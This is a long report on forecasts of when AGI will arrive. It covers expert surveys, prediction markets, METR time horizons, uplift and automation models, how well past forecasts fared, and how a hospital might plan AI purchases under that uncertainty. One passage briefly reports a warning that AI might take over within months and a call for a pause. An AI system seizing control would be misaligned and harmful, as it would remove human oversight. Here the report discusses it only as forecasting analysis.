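In the same wave, experts estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore saw a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, though their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. So most of the upheaval they expect in the next 14 years does not depend on AGI. They considered level 8 the most likely outcome, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal" technology, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take longer.

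### Crowd forecasts and public statements

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it as news arrives. The site combines the forecasts, and forecasters don't bet money. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as a dollar, if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

Both need a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Metaculus has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, each of which requires a system to pass a fixed list of tests. The strong version includes robotics, such as assembling a model car from written instructions, so a purely digital system could meet LEAP's definition but not Metaculus's strong one.

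Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters' expected wait under criteria like these has fallen from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. In early 2026 they wrote that the central estimates from prediction markets fell in the 2030s. Those dates are decades earlier than LEAP's. Passing a list of tests is easier than outperforming professionals in every occupation, since developers can see the tests in advance and train for them. People who choose to forecast AGI in their spare time may also expect more of it than the average researcher does.

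Company leaders tend to give even earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues mention credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI laboratories, who in early 2026 expected AGI within one to four years. Many public statements attach no probability to the date, so they are hard to compare with other forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts think superintelligence may arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase gives only the early end of a range. A journalist in 2023 could fairly have written that machines might outperform people at every task as soon as 2027, because AI Impacts' respondents gave that a 10% chance, but their middle date was 2047.

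In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's economists compared the company's staff with the public using the same questions. They found that 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same of theirs.

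Staff see new models early and use them heavily, so they may know more. But they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of rapid progress, and many of them do the kind of computer work that AI handles best. A care assistant who doubts that AI will do 80% of her job by 2030 is probably right, however much AI progresses in software. The public's two answers suggest that many people can imagine a jagged AI, one that could win a Nobel Prize but couldn't do most of their job.

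### How METR measures a time horizon

Trend forecasts start with something measurable, such as METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people take over each one. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)ᵏ]

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, P is the AI's chance of success, and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon at 50% success, because P is one half when t equals H. A horizon of 16 hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It doesn't measure the AI's own working time, which may be only minutes per attempt.

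The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but at three hours and six minutes for 80%. If the first figure is taken as 16 hours, the two points give a k of about 0.85, and the curve then gives the horizon for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
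| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 99% row is the less reliable because a handful of faulty tasks could distort it. Still, the table shows how a model that can do two days of a programmer's work can be unfit to prepare prescriptions unsupervised. If a hospital needs a 99% success rate, it can rely on the model only for tasks that take a person up to four minutes.

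For forecasting, the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete matters more than the current length. Anthropic's figures for its own models imply that this length doubled every 2.7 months in the year from March 2024 and every four months in the following year. At the slower pace, it would take 15 months to grow from twelve hours in March 2026 to a month of full-time work in the summer of 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

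LEAP's panellists were far more cautious about the same measure. Asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success, the median expert chose 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The best model had a horizon of an hour and a half when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings, or about ten months at one doubling every four months. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Even that pace would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts seem to have expected progress to slow sharply soon after 2026.

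### Why forecasters looked for another measure

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to forecast when AI would become an *automated coder*, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is difficult because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take as long as the one before.

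The second disagreement sounds minor, but a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the next doubling takes four months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 26 months | 35 months |
| The same | 40 months | 80 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 64 months | 229 months |

Ten doublings from 16 hours would bring the horizon to about eight years of full-time work. An automated coder that needed 20 doublings would arrive in three years if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, but in 19 years if each took 10% more. If doublings kept getting 10% shorter forever, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, which suggests that the formula cannot hold indefinitely.

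The AI Futures Project's model has a setting of this kind. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that changing this setting alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A few years of noisy measurements cannot determine the setting to within 10%, so a date from the older model mostly reflected what the modeller already believed about the shape of the curve.

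### The uplift model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, *uplift*, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. For example, programmers with an uplift of 2 work twice as fast. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the project models uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, and assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals. Starting from an uplift of 2, successive doublings of that part give uplifts of 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33.

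If U₀ is the uplift now, U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

months = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so uplift would reach the threshold in the spring of 2028. The other rows in the table change one estimate at a time.

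| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Date, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row shows why the team prefers uplift to time horizons. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the value in the full version of the model, delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by less than four months, so forecasters can disagree a good deal about what an automated coder requires and still get similar dates.

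Forecasters need to be much more careful about the present figure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. It is METR's estimate for the new recruits in its second experiment with programmers, and METR thinks the true figure was probably higher. The higher figure, 4, comes from Anthropic's staff survey. The two estimates measure roughly the same thing and were made within months of each other, but they lead to dates two and a half years apart. Combining the low figure with eight-month doublings moves the date to the middle of 2032, while combining the high one with 3.5-month doublings moves it to the spring of 2027.

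The doubling time also depends on weak evidence. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey coincided with Mythos Preview, a model well above the long-run trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

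He accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this hardly affects the doubling time unless they exaggerate more over time. His argument holds if they always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, but it is weaker when the first figure is as small as 1.25. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff had made a mistake of that size in the first survey, the true uplift would have been below 1, and there would be no growth rate to calculate.

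The full model adds several effects to this calculation, including changes in the supply of computing power and the research feedback loop. The team then combines the uplift result with two others, one based on time horizons and one on revenue. For the revenue method, the modellers guess how much the leading AI company would be earning when the automated coder arrived. That company's revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him a little more confident. The agreement is modest support at best, because he chose the estimates for all three, and the team admits that it may have leaned unconsciously towards what it already believed.

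Eli Lifland sets his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of good training data. Another forecaster on the team thought the model too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from almost 90% to 80% by January 2035. All of the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government held back the largest training runs, the automated coder could be delayed by years without proving the model wrong.

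### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters when Kwa reviewed it in February 2026. He built one with eight. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI has automated. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so fast that only the human share takes any time. The uplift is then

U = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI completes automated tasks instantly, Amdahl's law gives an uplift factor of 2 when half of the tasks are automated, 20 when 95% are and 100 when 99% are.

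What drives f upwards is *effective compute*, the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In the model, f follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%, which it never reaches:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)ᵛ

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the value of E at which AI has automated half the tasks, and v measures how readily extra capability turns into automation. More automation speeds up research, which makes algorithms more efficient and raises E further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

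The two models have the same core, though they look quite different. The left side of Kwa's equation, f/(1 − f), equals uplift minus 1. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus 1 must double at regular intervals, as the AI Futures Project assumes. Kwa starts with algorithms improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold. Uplift minus 1 then doubles about every nine months with v in the middle of his range, and every five or 14 months with v at the ends. Kokotajlo's five months is therefore about as fast as Kwa's starting figures allow.

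Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. His threshold corresponds to an uplift of 100, compared with 20 for Kokotajlo's. Under Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift would reach 100 in the spring of 2029, a year after reaching 20. The higher threshold therefore accounts for about one of the four years between the two forecasts, and slower growth accounts for most of the rest.

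Kwa made several assumptions that tend to delay the date, including that capability never grows faster than exponentially and that AI can never make up for a shortage of human work on the tasks that remain. When he varied each parameter in turn, only v and the rate at which research gets harder mattered much. The date usually fell before 2036 unless both were unfavourable. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

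That is a strong conclusion for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. The model's rough agreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore not independent confirmation. It has eight parameters, few enough for a reader to see which guess to question.

The first one to question is f. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Using 26% for f gives an uplift of 1.35. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and using 90% would give an uplift of 10. Neither figure quite measures f, because the first leaves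 out work that AI speeds up without taking over, and the second leaves out the hours that people spend deciding what code to write and checking it. But an outsider estimating f at a leading company would have little other evidence.

### Whether the dates can all be right

| Forecast | Event | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's estimates | A leading AI company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | 2028 |
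| METR's simpler model | AI has automated 99% of AI research and development | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | About 2057 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The events generally become more demanding from top to bottom, so a person could in principle accept all the dates except the two from AI Impacts, which conflict with each other. It is reasonable to expect an automated coder well before an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at everything, because AI companies face few of the usual barriers to automating their own work, while a profession that relies on unwritten knowledge could take much longer to automate.

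A gap of 25 years is harder to believe. In most of Kwa's simulations, AI research produces between 300 and 3,000 times as much per year by 2035 as it does today. Even at the lower rate, research from 2035 to 2057 would produce more than 6,000 years' worth of progress at today's pace. Anyone who accepts both forecasts has to believe either that AGI needs more research than that or that LEAP's panellists will take decades to recognise AGI.

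Sarma and colleagues reached a similar view of the field as a whole. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement about dates, but people who share a definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still disagree. LEAP's experts presumably don't expect research to speed up anything like 300-fold. They may think people will still be needed to choose what to study, or that experiments will slow progress however many AI researchers there are. For a hospital comparing 2032 with 2057, the difference comes mainly from that kind of disagreement, which no choice of definition will settle.

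## How far the forecasts can be trusted

A hospital deciding whether to believe a forecast of 2032 or 2057 has no good track record to consult, because no AGI forecast has yet proved correct. The closest substitutes are old predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed, and recent predictions about test scores, revenue and jobs.

### Ninety-five old predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 published predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common choice, made in 34 of the 95, was a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed,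 and 16 to 25 years was the most common choice among those too.

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's study, that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column as recording whether people were experts, when it recorded how they had arrived at a date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, the groups did differ. 54% of AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions.

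The preference for dates about twenty years away mostly remained after the correction. It looks like a habit, since people writing in 1970 and in 2010 can't both have been twenty years from AGI. But the habit doesn't show that any particular date is wrong. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 was naming 2030, which many forecasters now find plausible. The habit may have continued. The middle date was 2047 for AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 and 2050 for LEAP's experts in 2026 (if AGI arrives this century), which is 24 years ahead in both cases.

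Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor AGI forecasts before they examined any. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task, can break it into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster knows the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts AGI may wait decades to find out.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Short-term questions do provide feedback. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The forecasts included his own, as he had joined LEAP's panel in August 2025.

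| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
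| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI's capabilities most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

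He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months would bring it to 10% after another year and a half, while doubling it every six months would bring it to 32%. Doubling is the better guide while scores are low, though it has to stop before 100%.

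The rows in the table are not independent tests. Anyone who expected AI progress to slow in 2025 would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, so the table partly counts one mistake several times.

Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The forecasts were about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd was forecasting FrontierMath scores a year further ahead, and a year was enough for the score to more than double.

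In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 169 superforecasters and subject experts on forecasts they made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so the results are little help to a planner deciding whether to give superforecasters or AI researchers more weight on AGI.

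The forecasts of small economic effects have held up best. They can still be right if AI revenue beats expectations, because $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of American GDP.

This last result fits what both sides predicted, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the tools view, argue that better methods need not change the economy quickly. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. Eighteen months without large effects are also very weak evidence that such effects will take decades.

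The capability results favor the path view. Its supporters expected the trends to continue, and the trends continued faster than most people thought possible. This is evidence against a barrier in the near future, though none of the questions in the table tests whether a model could run a hospital ward.

### The mathematics miss

Forecasters made their worst mistake about mathematics. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024, and according to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054.

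OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. According to *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes* (Linford, 2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years for a solution, but it took 21 months.

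A median date allows for earlier ones, so the size of the error depends on the probability forecasters gave an early solution. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's experts gave 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040, on an easier question that also counted substantial help from AI. Events with a 7% probability happen about one time in fourteen. Still, if a reader had equally trusted Todd and a forecaster who said 50%, the reader should favour the second by about seven to one after the proof (0.5/0.07). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted the breakthrough, in a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

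Armstrong and Sotala had explained why such events are hard to predict. They distinguished grind, which takes a lot of work and money, from insight, which takes a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often come out late, but rarely by a ridiculous margin. As an example of insight, Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from the nineteenth century. They thought its age suggested that a solution was not close.

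The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that computing power can produce some kinds of insight, because thousands of agents can try ideas at once. If so, how long people had been stuck on a problem was a poor guide to how long AI would need. The same may not apply to AGI, since few jobs have anything like a proof checker.

### How *AI 2027* scored

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be concrete enough to test. Its scenario includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, so the AI Futures Project can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. At a pace of 75%, something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality.

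*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, and later data raised this to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

They also listed what they had got wrong. Their biggest error was expecting the public to pay more attention to AI, though they wonder if they chose the wrong survey to measure it. In the scenario, China has merged its AI projects by mid-2026 and the leading AI company has good protection against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. As far as they know, neither has happened. AI had also sped up research less than they predicted. They were too cautious about revenue. They predicted that the largest AI company would be earning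 $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion.

Events were always likely to move more slowly than the scenario, because its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but gave later median dates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading is useful because they wrote the numbers down in advance and published the failures, but they also decide what to count. In February, averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which were less favorable to their forecast, but another grader could have used the same data to call the scenario nearly on schedule. In August they also dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation.

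A more serious limit is that the grades cover only the period before the scenario's one-year leap from automated coding to superintelligence, and nothing that had happened by August could test that leap.

In November the project's view changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Because speed-ups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a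 50% chance of happening before 2029.

METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. For that range, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. A range that wide is a weak basis for moving a forecast date by more than a year.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people were reading too much into METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed. METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI much later usually accept that this may happen soon, but they think the next step will be slow because AI will need data from fields where it is hard to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

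Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. A forecaster should revise his dates as evidence comes in, but a hospital that had built its plans around his latest date would have rewritten them several times in a year.

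### Why AGI is harder to forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they consider 70% likely happen. Checking this takes dozens of questions with known answers. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasting question has an answer yet, and that people who are good at short, precise questions may be bad at long, vague ones. Even when AGI arrives, it will provide only one result, too few to measure anyone's calibration.

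People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have seen AI solving a Millennium problem as a reason to panic. He complains that people now dismiss each milestone once AI has passed it and name another. Dismissing a milestone is sometimes fair, because it can turn out to need less general ability than people assumed. Jaggedness also makes the remaining distance to AGI hard to judge. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

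Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which human experts score about 90%. GPT-3 scored 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% three years later, after which the leading models' scores were too close for the exam to distinguish between them. FrontierMath is now almost as useless for measuring further progress.

A rising score doesn't always mean rising ability. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The public learned this only on the day the company announced o3's score. This access is a good reason to ignore small differences between models on that test, but it can't explain the whole rise, because OpenAI's models later solved problems whose answers nobody had.

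Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same reports and often know one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes how several well-known commentators changed their dates after METR's report, most of whose best evidence outsiders could not see. The effect of shared sources is easy to calculate. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, then their average is as accurate as that of

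N = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent forecasters. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, N is about 1.9. Adding another thousand forecasters of the same kind would only raise it to about 2.

Shared incentives can also make forecasts agree. Laboratories raising money benefit when investors expect AGI soon, so early dates from several of them may reflect that motive more than independent judgement.

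### What LEAP's experts were asked

Even the meaning of a forecast can be unclear. LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress by 2030 came from a 2025 question in which panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would later choose each of three descriptions, of slow, moderate and rapid progress, as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the figure as a probability.

That November, critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may think the candidate is almost certain to win. Similarly, two experts could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Only the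 second expert sees any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

One of the report's authors defended the method, which lets the institute reward accurate answers even when no outside fact can settle the question, but the institute had corrected its wording by early December. The correction was quick and honest, but it could not supply the probabilities because nobody had asked for them.

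The critics also thought the "slow" description was too ambitious. It had AI completing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. No option described less progress, so a panellist who expected AI to stall would have had to treat "slow" as the nearest match.

Wording can matter far more than this. In a 2023 study by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was one in 15 million when they answered with odds after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. LEAP's forecasts of a test score on a given date deserve more trust than its broad scenarios, partly because people are less likely to read the question in different ways.

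### Forecasts that change events

A forecast of AGI, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare such forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry began using the law to plan research and investment, and every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it did not keep pace. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

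Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may attract money and researchers, which could bring it closer. Forecasts of a late arrival may do the reverse. This makes investment harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues treat heavy spending on AI as a fairly robust sign that the industry expects progress soon, but if investors are acting on published forecasts, their spending is not independent evidence for those forecasts.

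A forecast can also prevent the thing it predicts. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. If governments imposed one and no takeover followed, nobody could tell whether the pause had prevented it or the forecast had been wrong.

### Direction and range

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat any particular year as tentative but to take the overall shift towards earlier dates seriously. They consider it a robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it, although their shared sources make the agreement weaker evidence. They rate forecasts of economic effects as a weak signal, even though these did best in Todd's comparison. The record is short, and the forecasters could have been right simply because little changes in 18 months.

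A steady drift towards earlier dates also suggests that the older forecasts left something out. If AI researchers could have predicted that their next survey would give an earlier date, they should have given that date already. So it is reasonable to suspect that the large surveys still give dates somewhat too late, though we can't tell from the drift by how much. Kokotajlo's estimates, by contrast, have moved both ways, as one would expect from someone reacting to news.

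The forecasts vary widely, but for some decisions they all support the same choice. A student who enters medical school next year may work until about 2070. Even the answers of LEAP's experts, who are among the more cautious forecasters, imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. A health service planning that student's career should therefore allow for AGI.

The forecasts disagree about how capable AI will become during a software contract that runs until the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%, so they must think it very unlikely by 2027. A hospital that can't tell which group is right needs contract terms it could accept in either case.

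## How to plan adoption when the arrival date is unknown

A hospital that follows the tools view starts with a problem it wants to solve. If discharge letters go out late, it looks for a tool that would speed them up, buys or builds it, and keeps it only if the letters go out sooner. Managers can follow this plan without an opinion about AGI, and they find out within a year or two whether the money was well spent.

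A hospital that follows the path view expects newer products to soon outperform anything it buys this year. It therefore treats the model as replaceable and spends more of its budget on things that will outlast the product, such as well-organised records, staff who know how to test a model, and contracts that let it change supplier.

The plans overlap, since nobody can judge a letter-writing model without some way of testing it. They differ most on spending that isn't tied to a project. A hospital with no pressing problem for AI to solve would spend nothing on AI under the tools plan but would keep paying for preparation under the path plan.

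### Pilots that never add up, and a future that never comes

Critics of the tools plan usually complain that it produces scattered pilots. The Tuck School of Business's *Beyond Task Replacement* (2025) argues that established companies keep launching pilots that rarely grow into anything larger. It compares them with the retailer Sears, which treated the web as one more catalogue while Amazon built a new kind of business around it. The paper suggests that managers ask how they would design the organisation if cognitive work were nearly free.

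The evidence for this is thin. The post cites an MIT report that found 95% of organisations had seen no return from generative AI, but the J-curve is a reason to expect poor early returns even from projects that later succeed. The comparison of Sears and Amazon is a single example chosen with hindsight, and plenty of companies that built themselves around the web in the 1990s went bankrupt. The post also says that small pilots reduce risk in regulated fields such as healthcare, though it calls stopping there a mistake.

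The complaint is more convincing for problems that no single department owns. Suppose ten hospital departments each buy a good tool. All ten pilots could succeed by their own measures without patients going home any sooner, because everyone is waiting for the pharmacy. A plan that covers only departmental problems will not fix that delay, and the hospital will also have paid ten times to connect software to the same records.

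The path plan can waste money in ways that are harder to detect. If managers justify a records project by what models will do in 2030, nobody can call it a failure before 2030. And if models improve as quickly as the plan's supporters expect, a later model may handle untidy records, and the hospital will have paid for years of tidying it didn't need. Test cases are a safer investment, because a hospital has to check a model however capable it is. The right to change supplier is also fairly safe, since it costs little to write into a contract.

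### What happens when a better product comes along

A simple calculation helps to decide between the plans. Suppose a specialised tool costs 300,000 to introduce and saves 150,000 a year for up to five years. If nothing replaced it, it would save 750,000. Let p be the chance in each year that a better product replaces it, and assume that the savings stop from the start of that year. The expected savings are

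S = 150,000 × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)⁵]

| Yearly chance of replacement | Chance the tool lasts five years | Expected savings | Savings minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 645,000 | +345,000 |
| 10% | 59% | 553,000 | +253,000 |
| 20% | 33% | 403,000 | +103,000 |
| 30% | 17% | 291,000 | −9,000 |
| 40% | 8% | 208,000 | −92,000 |

The hospital breaks even at a yearly chance of about 29%. At the same price, the tool is an excellent purchase in the first row and a small loss in the fourth.

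The formula does not include the date of AGI. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or less than 2% a year if spread evenly. If only AGI could replace the tool, a manager who agreed with them would expect to save more than 700,000 and would readily buy it. But ordinary product improvements can replace a tool much sooner, as when a general-purpose model overtook Google DeepMind's specialised mathematics systems in about a year. So even a manager who is sure that AGI is fifty years away can lose money by assuming that this year's software will last five years.

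Two managers who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive may still agree about p, and in that case they should make the same purchase. They can roughly estimate p from how often hospitals have replaced products of the same kind, though that history will be misleading if general-purpose models have only just begun to do the job those products do.

The chance that something better goes on sale is usually higher than p, because an old tool doesn't stop working when a rival appears. The hospital can keep it until the new tool's advantage justifies the cost of switching or the supplier ends support. In medicine, an inferior tool may stay in use for years because its successor must be approved and tested.

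Quick returns make a purchase much safer. If the tool saved 300,000 a year instead of 150,000, it would break even at a yearly replacement chance of about 49%. A hospital that can't estimate this chance could favour projects that recover their cost within a year.

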